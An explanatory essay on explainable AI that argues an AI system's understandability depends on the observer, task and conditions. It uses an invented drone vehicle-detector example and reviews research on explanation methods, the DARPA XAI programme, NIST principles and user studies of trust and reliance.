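# How the understandability of an AI system depends on the person observing it

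## What is an understandable AI system?

An AI system is understandable to a person when they can grasp what it does and why, well enough for their task. This depends on what the person knows and the circumstances in which they encounter the system, so one person may understand a system that another does not. An engineer may understand an image-recognition program that confuses the soldier who uses it, and the soldier may find the program clear in a classroom but confusing in combat. An *observer* is anyone who has to make sense of an AI system, such as a developer, tester, operator, commander, patient or investigator.

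Computer scientists call a system a black box when people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not what happens in between. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) defines a black box as a system whose internal workings are opaque "to the observer". The field that tries to explain such systems is called explainable AI, or XAI. Interest in it grew after a US military research programme adopted the name in 2016.

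### One label and four terms

In an invented example, a drone films a road from above. A detector, a neural network trained on thousands of labelled photographs to find vehicles, draws a box around one and labels it "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.87. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how strongly the network's calculation favours that label. The score alone doesn't show that 87 out of 100 vehicles with this score are launchers. Somebody has to check that against vehicles of known identity. The way a console displays the score also affects how people interpret it.

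*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives a less extreme example. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds research for the US military. In the paper's drawing, a network labels a picture as a cat with a probability of 0.93, but the user still wants to know why it chose that label and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

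*Transparency* is how much of a system's state, reasoning and limits is visible, whether or not anyone understands it. Suppose the manufacturer hands over the detector's code, its training photographs and all of its parameters (the millions of numbers that training adjusted). The detector is now highly transparent, but the operator at the console understands the box on her screen no better than before.

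*Explainability* is how far anyone can account for a system's outputs in terms an observer can use. An *explanation* is information for an observer about why the system produced an output, for example a note that the network responded to a long tube on the bed of the truck. *Understandability* is how far a given observer can grasp what the system does and why, relative to what a given task requires. The note about the tube might be enough for an operator who only has to decide whether to send the drone round again, but an engineer who wants to know why the detector confuses launchers with crane trucks would need much more information.

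*Predictability* is how well an observer can foresee what the system will do, whether or not they know why. An operator who has watched the detector for months may know that it mistakes crane trucks for launchers when the sun is low, without knowing the cause. An engineer may be able to explain exactly why the detector made that mistake yesterday and still not know how it will behave over snow.

People can predict a system without understanding it, but only to a degree. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) holds that nobody can be completely confident how an opaque system will behave in a particular deployment, so it always remains partly unpredictable to its users. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a technical reason: small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and testers cannot check every condition in advance. The operator's months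 of watching are therefore most useful for predicting the system in conditions like those she has already seen.

Other writers divide these concepts differently. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates the requirement that AI do what we expect from the requirement that it do so for intelligible reasons. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, uses transparency as an umbrella term for explainability, understandability, predictability and other concepts. Gunning and Aha include in explainable AI the ability to convey how a system will behave in future. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) ties explanation to prediction more closely still, because it asks that users know which factors caused an action and so can predict how a changed situation would have altered it. If one government promises "transparent" weapons and another promises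 "explainable" ones, they may therefore mean the same thing or quite different things.

### What five observers need to know

The developer of the launcher detector wants to know what in the image produced the 0.87, and whether the network learned to rely on something irrelevant in the training photographs. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by the watermarks and copyright tags on the photographs. If most launchers in the training set stood on sand, the detector may have learned to detect sand.

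A tester cares less about this one vehicle than about how often labels with such a score are right, and how that changes with terrain, weather, height, and an enemy's attempts to cover or repaint his vehicles. Her findings set the limits within which others should use the detector.

The operator sees the label and has perhaps a few seconds. She needs to know whether to believe it this time, what else the vehicle could be, and how she can check.

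Her commander doesn't need an explanation in terms of pixels. He has to decide whether the detector is good enough for this kind of mission and how much human checking it needs. According to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a force's readiness depends partly on whether users understand what the AI can and cannot do, and whether there is clear doctrine on when it may act without direct human intervention. The commander also has legal duties. The first legal question listed in the Lieber Institute article *AI, the Box, and the Black* (June 2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. In the law of armed conflict, to discriminate is to tell military targets from civilians.

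If a strike turns out to have hit a crane truck, an investigator needs several records to reconstruct the event: the original image, the version of the detector that was running, the screen as the operator saw it, and what the operator's training had covered. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* warns that poor explainability hinders the diagnosis of failures. Missing records also hinder it, and no method of explanation can make up for them.

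The Swedish Defence Research Agency divided its work along similar lines in 2020. Mohan reports that it wanted to help military end users form a mental picture of how AI systems work, let specialists learn from the systems' hidden tactical and strategic behaviour, and help developers find faults before deployment. It also aimed to improve compliance with the rules of war.

### Three sources of opacity

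The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), gave three reasons why people cannot see how a machine-learning system reaches its results. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state withholds the workings. The maker of the launcher detector may guard its training photographs as a trade secret, and the defence ministry may classify them because an enemy who knew what the network responds to could disguise his vehicles. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code. The third is the scale of the model. Even a person who can read the code and has access to every file faces a calculation over so many quantities at once that it does not resemble human reasoning.

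Technical literacy depends on the observer, so a course in machine learning can reduce this kind of opacity for one person without changing the detector. The effect of secrecy also varies between people, but it depends on their access rather than their ability. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* uses a shorter list of opaque systems from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. It includes only proprietary systems, which may be transparent to their creators, and systems too complex for any human to understand. The list omits the case of someone who has full access to a fairly simple model but lacks the training to read it, as plenty of operators would.

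However, training people does not make every system understandable to them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people who are competent to understand a machine may still be unable to do so in practice because it has too many nodes and connections for anyone to examine. The paper also describes systems that are opaque in principle. Such a system has determined part of its own program, and people may not even know which elements came directly from humans, which follow logically from what humans put in, and which the system learned statistically from data. The launcher detector fits this description because no engineer wrote a rule about tubes.

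However, "in principle" is a strong phrase. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, already cited work that visualised the layers of image networks and linked individual nodes to recognisable concepts. Researchers can recover part of what a network has learned, even if nobody can understand all of it. Systems that don't use machine learning can also be hard to understand. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* notes that planning programs search so far ahead that people cannot verify the result.

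### Kinds of explanation

Engineers can make a system explainable by choosing a model simple enough for people to follow, such as a short decision tree, or by keeping a complex model and adding an explanation afterwards. Mohan reports that the simple models have proved limited in real applications and that the best-performing models tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha draw this trade-off in a graph they call notional, so it illustrates a belief about the field rather than measurements.

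Five kinds of explanation are common. One is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. If the launcher detector also received the vehicle's length and speed, the scores might be +0.30 for length and −0.05 for speed (invented figures). One way to compute these scores is to vary the input many times, record how the output changes and fit a simple model to the results. DARPA's call cited a method of this kind by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, which works on any model because it treats the model as a black box.

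An image heat map applies the same idea to a picture by colouring the regions that most affected the score. If the map highlighted the sand around the truck, that would show the detector was badly trained. Highlighting on the truck bed is a better sign, but the viewer still has to guess whether the network responded to the tube or to its shadow.

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, painting the tube out of the image lowers the score to 0.20 (also an invented number). This is a fairly direct answer to "why this and not something else?" Usually many changes would change the output, and somebody has to choose which to show.

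An explanation by similar past cases shows the new image beside earlier ones that the network treats as similar. An operator who sees three confirmed launchers and one crane truck can compare them with the new image using her own knowledge of vehicles, without any mathematics. But the network's measure of similarity may depend on features she would never think to compare.

A written rationale gives the reason for a system's output in a sentence. In Gunning and Aha's cat example, it mentions fur, whiskers and claws. Anyone can read it, but this can be misleading because a sentence can sound right and have little to do with the system's calculation. One approach in DARPA's call was to train a second network to write explanations without explicitly identifying the features that the original network used. Another was to use story generation to "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's reasoning.

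The same worry applies to every explanation from a stand-in model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* notes that the stand-in inherently differs from how the system really operates. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes a balance between soundness, meaning how true an explanation is to the model, and completeness, meaning how widely it applies. A complete but unsound explanation is likely to be too broad to inform anyone, and a sound but incomplete one may be too specific to be useful. The right balance depends on the observer. The developer tracing one fault can use a narrow explanation as long as it is accurate, whereas the commander needs one that holds across a whole mission.

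### Five factors in the observer's situation

*Expertise* is what the observer knows about the subject matter, such as military vehicles, and about how AI systems work; many people have one kind without the other. *Cognitive load* is the demand a task places on the observer's working memory and attention at a given moment. The *interface* is the displays and controls she uses to work with the system. Puscas (2022) explains in *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an interface lets operators monitor a remote system and take back manual control when necessary, though how well this works depends on their training and the context of use. *Experience* is what the observer has learned from working with this particular system, including its mistakes. *Trust* is her willingness to rely on the system's output when she cannot fully check it.

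Several other terms describe the effects of these factors. A *mental model* is an observer's picture of how a system behaves and when it fails. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An operator who focuses on the box around the truck and misses the school beside it loses some of this awareness. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. *Over-reliance* means following a wrong output, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a correct one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

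### Where the military discussion began

DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). It published the call for proposals on 10 August 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. The call gave a short history of the problem. Early AI programs reasoned in logical steps, using symbols that people could more or less read, and could produce a trace of those steps as an explanation. But they were expensive to build and broke down easily in the real world. The machine-learning methods that overtook them worked better but were harder to explain.

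The programme was for end users who depend on an AI system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst who has to know why an algorithm flagged certain activity for investigation. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha insist that explanations should be judged by whether they help people, which requires experiments with human users. The plan was to compare users who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, along with a control group using a conventional system, and to measure their satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust.

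In its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), DARPA told applicants that the user would be an expert in the subject matter but not in AI. The main evaluations would use people of average expertise in their field and would not compare levels of expertise, and teams did not have to tailor explanations to what a user knew. Holding expertise constant is a sensible way to isolate the effect of an explanation, but it meant that the evaluations would not test whether an explanation that helped one kind of user would help another.

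The diplomatic discussion has a different origin. On 22 September 2020, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, the same week that government experts met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action. According to UNIDIR's press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), the reason for the study was that predictability and understandability were central to the talks, yet there was still "significant ambiguity" about what the two words meant, what part they played in compliance with international law, and how to measure or enforce an appropriate level of either.

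Holland Michel asked what level of each is appropriate for an AI weapon "in any given instance of use". Under that wording, the same weapon could have different requirements on different missions. He recommended that governments adopt a common vocabulary, study the factors that determine the appropriate level and develop standard measures for it. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still includes the "black box" nature of AI systems among the technological risks of military AI.

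## Does understandability belong to the system or to the observer?

Holland Michel asked what level of understandability an AI weapon needs in a given instance of use, but he left open whether understandability is a property of the weapon, like its weight, or a relation between the weapon and a person, like being within reach. The same shelf, at the same height, may be within reach for an adult and out of reach for a child.

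### The case for a relation

Philosophers of science met this problem in computer simulations, whose calculations nobody can follow in full. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the parts that bear on whether its result is justified. Which elements are relevant can also differ between people. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

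Read strictly, the definition makes a process opaque to anyone who does not know all of its relevant elements. The launcher detector is therefore opaque to both the engineer who built it and the operator. Humphreys notes that readers can define partial opacity for themselves, and partial opacity is more useful for comparing observers.

He also defined a stronger kind, essential opacity, in which X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of a process. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies the definition to AI, points out that "impossible" is meant practically and depends on the agent's time, money and computing power. Durán and Formanek later revised the definition, replacing knowledge with access, so that a process is opaque to X if X cannot reach and survey every step of its justification (quoted in *Deep opacity and AI*, 2025). This version covers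 two of Burrell's sources of opacity, secrecy and scale.

These definitions concern what a person knows, whereas *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) concerns what she asks. Van Fraassen held that an explanation answers a why-question, and that three things determine the question. The topic is the fact she wants explained, the contrast class is the set of alternatives she has in mind, including the topic, and the relevance relation determines what sort of reason she wants, such as a cause, a motive or a function. Eve's offer of an apple explains why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, but somebody who asks why he ate it rather than refused it probably wants to know his motives.

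Suppose the operator asks why the detector printed "rocket launcher". If she wants to know why it printed any label at all, a good answer is that a long, heavy truck is in clear view. If she wants to know why it didn't print "crane truck", that answer is useless because it would be equally true of a crane truck, and she needs to hear about the tube instead.

Van Fraassen judged an answer partly by how far it shifts probability towards the topic and away from its rivals. In an invented example, someone who knows the detector but has not seen the image gives a 40% chance to "rocket launcher", 40% to "crane truck" and 20% to no label. When she hears about the long, heavy truck, she revises these to 48%, 48% and 4%. The odds of "rocket launcher" over no label rise from 2:1 to 12:1, but the odds over "crane truck" are still even. When she also hears about the tube, her figures become 88%, 8% and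 4%, and the odds over "crane truck" rise to 11:1.

Heat maps often fail on the second kind of contrast. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps can show a viewer which part of the picture mattered, but not why the network chose the dog over the flute.

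The developer may have the same topic and contrast as the operator but want a different kind of reason, namely what in the training photographs taught the network to respond to tubes. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation, so almost anything could count as an explanation. The objection has less force for software, because an engineer can paint the tube out of the image and see whether the label changes. The observer's choice of question does not affect which causes were at work.

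*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003; published in a journal in 2005) proposes a test of understanding. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Which theories pass depends on the context and can change over time. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see, without solving an equation, that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure.

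De Regt and Dieks wrote about scientific theories, but their test also applies to machines. An engineer who learns that most launchers in the training photographs stood on sand can predict, without running the detector, that it may score a crane truck in the desert too high. She understands something about the detector even though she could never reproduce its arithmetic. The operator doesn't get this kind of insight from remembering the detector's errors in low sun.

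In later work, de Regt (2015) argued in *Scientific understanding* that understanding a phenomenon is the ability to use a theory to predict how it will behave, and that the theory has to be intelligible but need not be true. This standard is lenient for military use. An operator may believe that the detector responds to tubes when it really responds to the shadows they cast, and her predictions will be good in sunlight but fail on an overcast day.

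### Observer, system, task and conditions

These accounts can be written in the form "observer O understands system S for task T under conditions C." The invented example below starts with a trained operator who understands the detector, then changes one term at a time.

| Term changed | New value | Does O understand S for T under C? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A trained operator, the detector with a note about the tube, the task of deciding whether to send the drone round again, two minutes in a quiet classroom | Yes |
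| Observer | A recruit who cannot tell a launcher from a crane truck | No |
| System | The same detector without the note | No |
| Task | Estimating how often the label will be wrong over snow | No |
| Conditions | Five seconds, with four video feeds to watch | No |

The recruit reads the same note as the operator, but he doesn't know why a tube matters. When the task changes, the detector is as clear as before, but the operator needs to know more about it. A successful classroom demonstration is weak evidence about combat because the conditions are different. Answering yes or no to whether someone understands the system is a simplification, because understanding comes in degrees and somebody has to decide how much is enough for the task.

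### The case for a property of the system

Some systems are nevertheless simpler than others. The engineer, the operator and the recruit can all follow a rule with three conditions more easily than a network with millions of parameters.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the term "simulatability" for transparency in the strictest sense, where a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that a large model can need little work for a single prediction. A full decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions per prediction has more than a million end points, too many for anyone to survey, but a person can check one prediction by answering 20 questions.

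Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. But human capacity is limited, so he thinks the ambiguity can only span several orders of magnitude. Suppose, with invented figures, that the launcher detector performs ten billion multiplications for each image. A person doing one every ten seconds without sleeping would need more than 3,000 years to work through a single image. A colleague ten times as fast would still need more than 300, so the difference between them doesn't matter in practice.

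Rudin argues that designers should restrict the form of their models from the start so that people can follow them. For data in tables, she often measures how easy a model is to follow by its sparsity, or how few elements it uses, because people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate.

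The shorter model has advantages that don't depend on who reads it. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 2% of forms with two entries. A reader can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

She also denies that greater explainability has to reduce accuracy, as it does in DARPA's notional graph. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she would forbid a black box in any high-stakes decision unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model comes close to its accuracy. If she is right, a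 buyer can often get a system that is easier for every observer to understand, with little or no loss of accuracy. However, her evidence comes mostly from structured data, and the launcher detector is a computer vision system. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is also much harder to define.

### Whether the two views conflict

Lipton and Rudin mostly vary the system and keep the observer, task and conditions fixed, whereas the relational view keeps the system fixed and varies one of the others. Both can be right. As a rough model, a person understands a system if checking an output takes no more steps than she can manage at that moment. In an invented example, a rule list needs 3 steps, a decision tree 20 and the detector ten billion. The operator can manage 30 steps at a desk with pen and paper, but only 5 in combat. She can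 therefore understand the rule list in both places, the tree only at the desk, and the detector in neither. In this model, the observer's situation matters most for systems of moderate complexity.

The rough model assumes that everyone counts the same steps, but Humphreys's example of the proof shows that they don't. A vehicle specialist may recognize "launcher with its tube lowered" as one thing, while a recruit has to work it out from the wheels, the bed, the tube and its angle. Which of two systems is easier to understand can therefore depend on the observer. A radar engineer may prefer three rules about radar reflections, but an infantry sergeant may do better with three photographs of similar vehicles, even if the network compared thousands of numbers to select them.

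Neither Lipton nor Rudin denies this. Lipton concludes that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin says that interpretability is domain-specific, that an interpretable model may be "useful to someone", and that sparsity helps only in some domains. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but also describes interpretability as often subjective.

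The stronger claim that a simple model is understandable without qualification does conflict with the relational view. A clerk can work through all three rules about age and past crimes without knowing whether they would hold in another country. He understands the model well enough to calculate its output, but not to decide where to use it.

### A standard for a named observer

If understandability is always relative to an observer, there seems to be no standard by which a system could fail to be understandable. A manufacturer can answer any complaint by saying that its engineers understand the system, and a ministry can blame any confused operator for being the wrong observer.

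Understandability can still be a testable requirement if somebody names the observer and the task. Building codes do this for reach when they set the height of a light switch by what a person in a wheelchair can reach. A hypothetical requirement for the launcher detector might be that, out of 50 operators who have completed the standard course, at least 45 must say correctly whether the label depended on the tube in at least 18 of 20 test images, with ten seconds for each image and two other video feeds running. Anyone can run that trial, and the detector can fail it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a simpler measure of the same kind, the share of correct answers that people gave about a formula's output.

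In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) list the kinds of observers an AI system can have. They define interpretability as how far an agent gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and visible workings. On this definition, interpretability is a relation between the system and the agent, and what the agent needs depends on its role.

In their military scenario, a machine-learning system helps a coalition recognise a person it intends to kill or capture. The creators are the military staff and contractors who built the system. The operators are the analysts who query it and pass on the results. The executor is the mission commander, who decides whether to engage. The decision-subject is the target, or whoever the system identified as the target. The data-subjects are people whose personal data was used to train the system, such as other individuals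 of interest and their associates. If a tribunal later examines the order, its jurors are the examiners.

Tomsett and colleagues think the commander needs explanations of the outputs but would gain little from seeing the system's internal workings. Data-subjects never see an output, so only transparency can help them. The jurors need both explanations and transparency, and any explanation they receive should be identical to the one the system gave at the time. The system must therefore store its explanations or be able to regenerate them exactly, which may take a lot of resources if the model keeps learning. The target would like to know how to avoid detection, and a requirement that the system be "understandable" would cover him too unless it named the intended observers.

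A role is still a coarse description of a person. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that role-based schemes confuse expertise with needs and treat roles as fairly static. An auditor may want the same detail about a single case as the developer but lack the developer's training. We can infer a good deal about someone's task from the title "mission commander", but nothing about how much they know about machine learning or how long they have been awake.

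The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the observer into a general principle. In its report, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose four principles for systems that have to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
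- Explanation Accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident.

Only the second principle, Meaningful, makes a person's understanding the test. The third requires accuracy, which excludes explanations that are clear but false. If the launcher detector responded to a shadow, a note about the tube could satisfy the Meaningful principle but would be inaccurate. A tester can check the fourth by showing a bird classifier an apple and seeing whether it still labels it as a bird species.

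Accuracy and meaning can also conflict. Phillips and colleagues cite the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out why the forecasters issued it. Its brevity suits a broad public that must act at once, whereas an engineer debugging a system may want a long technical account. They add that what people find meaningful depends on their prior knowledge and changes as they gain experience with a system, so a result from a user's first week of training may not hold a year later.

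The word "intended" weakens the principle, because a manufacturer who names only analysts as the recipients can satisfy it with a system that a tribunal cannot understand. Phillips and colleagues also say that work on measuring meaningfulness is unfinished, because it needs protocols that adapt to different audiences. A buyer who wants the commander and the tribunal to understand the system too has to name them in the contract, unless a legal rule already does so.

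## How can we tell whether someone understands a system?

A buyer who has named the observer and the task still has to choose a test. The simplest is to ask the observer whether she understands the system. A tester can also have her predict its output, predict how changing the input would change the output, or spot its errors. The most demanding test is whether she relies on the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

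These tests range from what the observer feels to what she can do, but passing a harder one doesn't guarantee passing the easier ones. For example, an operator who knows crane trucks well may catch the launcher detector's mistakes without knowing how the detector works.

### Asking people whether they understand

In a typical questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the model works" on a scale from 1 to 5. Questionnaires are easy to run, and only the observer can report how clear something felt to her. However, she may be wrong about how well she understands the model.

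The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002) that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. Participants rated their understanding of things such as zips and locks, then wrote out step by step how each one worked. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for facts and procedures. People usually notice at once if they don't know the capital of a country, but they may not notice that they can't say what holds a zip's teeth together, because they can picture it closing.

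In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in explainable AI. They studied 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers online, none of them technical users. Participants saw feature attributions for single predictions, computed with a common method called SHAP, and had to work out how the model behaved in general. Their ratings of their own understanding also fell after the researchers examined that understanding.

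Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested explanations from a much newer system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people online, nearly all of whom used AI at least weekly. Each participant looked at seven charts and heat maps about a model's predictions on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. They saw each picture once without an explanation and once with GPT-5.6 Sol's written explanation of how to read it. With the explanation, the average rating of understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and the average rating of trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. A smaller study with GPT-4o in October 2025 had found similar gains.

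These results show only that people felt they understood more, because no participant had to predict an output, find an error or make a decision. Truss and colleagues accept that a logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding. For high-stakes uses, they recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

The trust ratings have another weakness. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and its text about the circuit boards mentioned a study in which heat maps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading that could make someone trust the system more without helping them understand the heat map any better.

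One way to test understanding is to give some participants a fluent but misleading explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which Lakkaraju and Bastani did this with a biased model. Participants trusted the model almost ten times more when the explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed its bias.

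Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it.

### Predicting what the system will do

In a forward simulation test, the observer sees an input, sometimes with an explanation, and predicts the system's output. A good score suggests that her mental model works for inputs like those in the test, but she may instead have found a shortcut. Suppose the detector rejects 90 of every 100 trucks. Someone who always predicts "not a launcher" will then score 90%.

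Changing the input makes such guessing harder. The tester can paint the tube out of an image and ask the observer what label the detector will give now. The tester has to remove the tube but leave its shadow to distinguish an observer who thinks the detector responds to tubes from one who thinks it responds to their shadows. How much the test reveals therefore depends on which changes the tester thinks to try.

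Prediction tests also force people to study the system, which they may not do in real work. Buçinca and colleagues call such exercises proxy tasks, and ran two online experiments to see whether results from these tasks carry over to real decisions. American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was wrong in a quarter of the cases. Its judgments were explained with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

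In one experiment, 183 people had to predict an AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either of two explanations. They trusted the AI slightly more when its explanation showed similar meals, and 62% preferred that version.

In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 received both advice and explanations. This time 63% preferred the ingredient lists, which also got higher trust ratings (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 for the similar meals). But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% with the ingredient lists.

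The prediction test showed no difference between two explanations that were 15 points apart when people had to resist bad advice. Participants' trust and preference ratings from the real decisions favoured the worse explanation, and their ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the two.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect the reason is mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and take the AI's advice. The researchers also asked 11 people to judge the meals while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction test. Thinking aloud may have made them examine the explanations more closely.

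The experiments used a simulated AI and untrained people, and each participant saw only about three errors with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The results are good evidence that a prediction test can mislead, though not that it always does.

### Spotting errors

The most useful thing for an operator to know may be when the detector is wrong. A test of this has to count the correct labels she rejects as well as the errors she catches, because someone who rejects every label will catch every error. The error rate also matters, because an operator who knows that one label in five is false will probably check more carefully than one whose detector hasn't failed for a month.

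Explanations don't reliably help people reject bad advice from an AI. *From model failure to system harm* describes an earlier randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect them from following the bad advice.

However, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations reduced errors of judgement among people without medical training reading radiology reports, even when the AI's recommendation was wrong. It attributes the benefit to self-monitoring, meaning that the explanations prompted readers to check their own thinking. If so, an explanation can help someone catch an error without teaching them much about the system.

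### Relying on the system appropriately

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Counting how often a person agrees with the AI can't measure this, since she may have reached the same answers without it.

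In most of the experiments, people therefore answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Two ratios summarise the results. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong accept correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right keep it despite wrong advice.

Suppose an operator labels each of 100 vehicles "launcher" or "not a launcher", and the detector is right about 80 of them. Her first answer is wrong for 30 of those 80. Of the 20 vehicles the detector gets wrong, her first answer is right for 12. She never changes her answer when the detector agrees with her. The manufacturer can offer two explanations, A and B. The figures are invented.

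| Detector's label | Operator's first answer | Cases | Correct at the end with A | Correct at the end with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 80 | 81 |

Accuracy is one case higher with B. B raises relative AI reliance from 80% (24 of 30) to 93% (28 of 30), but it lowers relative self-reliance from 50% (6 of 12) to 25% (3 of 12), so the operator catches half as many of the detector's errors.

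Which explanation is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With A, she follows 14 wrong labels and rejects 6 right ones, and with B, she follows 17 wrong labels and rejects 2 right ones. If following a wrong label does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 34 units with A and 36 with B, so A is better.

The result also depends on the detector's accuracy. If it is right only 60 times in 100 over new terrain and the operator's habits stay the same, the operator would average 67.5 correct answers with explanation A and 64.5 with B. Someone who saw only the accuracy results from the original terrain would have chosen B, which does worse in the new terrain.

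Real experiments have found similar trade-offs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone. But people who saw examples had a relative self-reliance 1.0 to 24.6% lower (95% confidence interval) than people who saw no explanation. By contrast, similar cases helped people resist bad advice in the experiment on meals. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the meal experiment compared similar cases with lists of ingredients. Together, though, they make it hard to call any one kind of explanation the best for catching errors.

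Newer experiments also show why the two ratios matter. In one comparison, plain-language explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points, and in another by 3.8. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which reports these results, warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

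*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful gain in average accuracy from explanations written by a language model. People's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. The persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable, which would be a problem for an operator with only seconds to decide.

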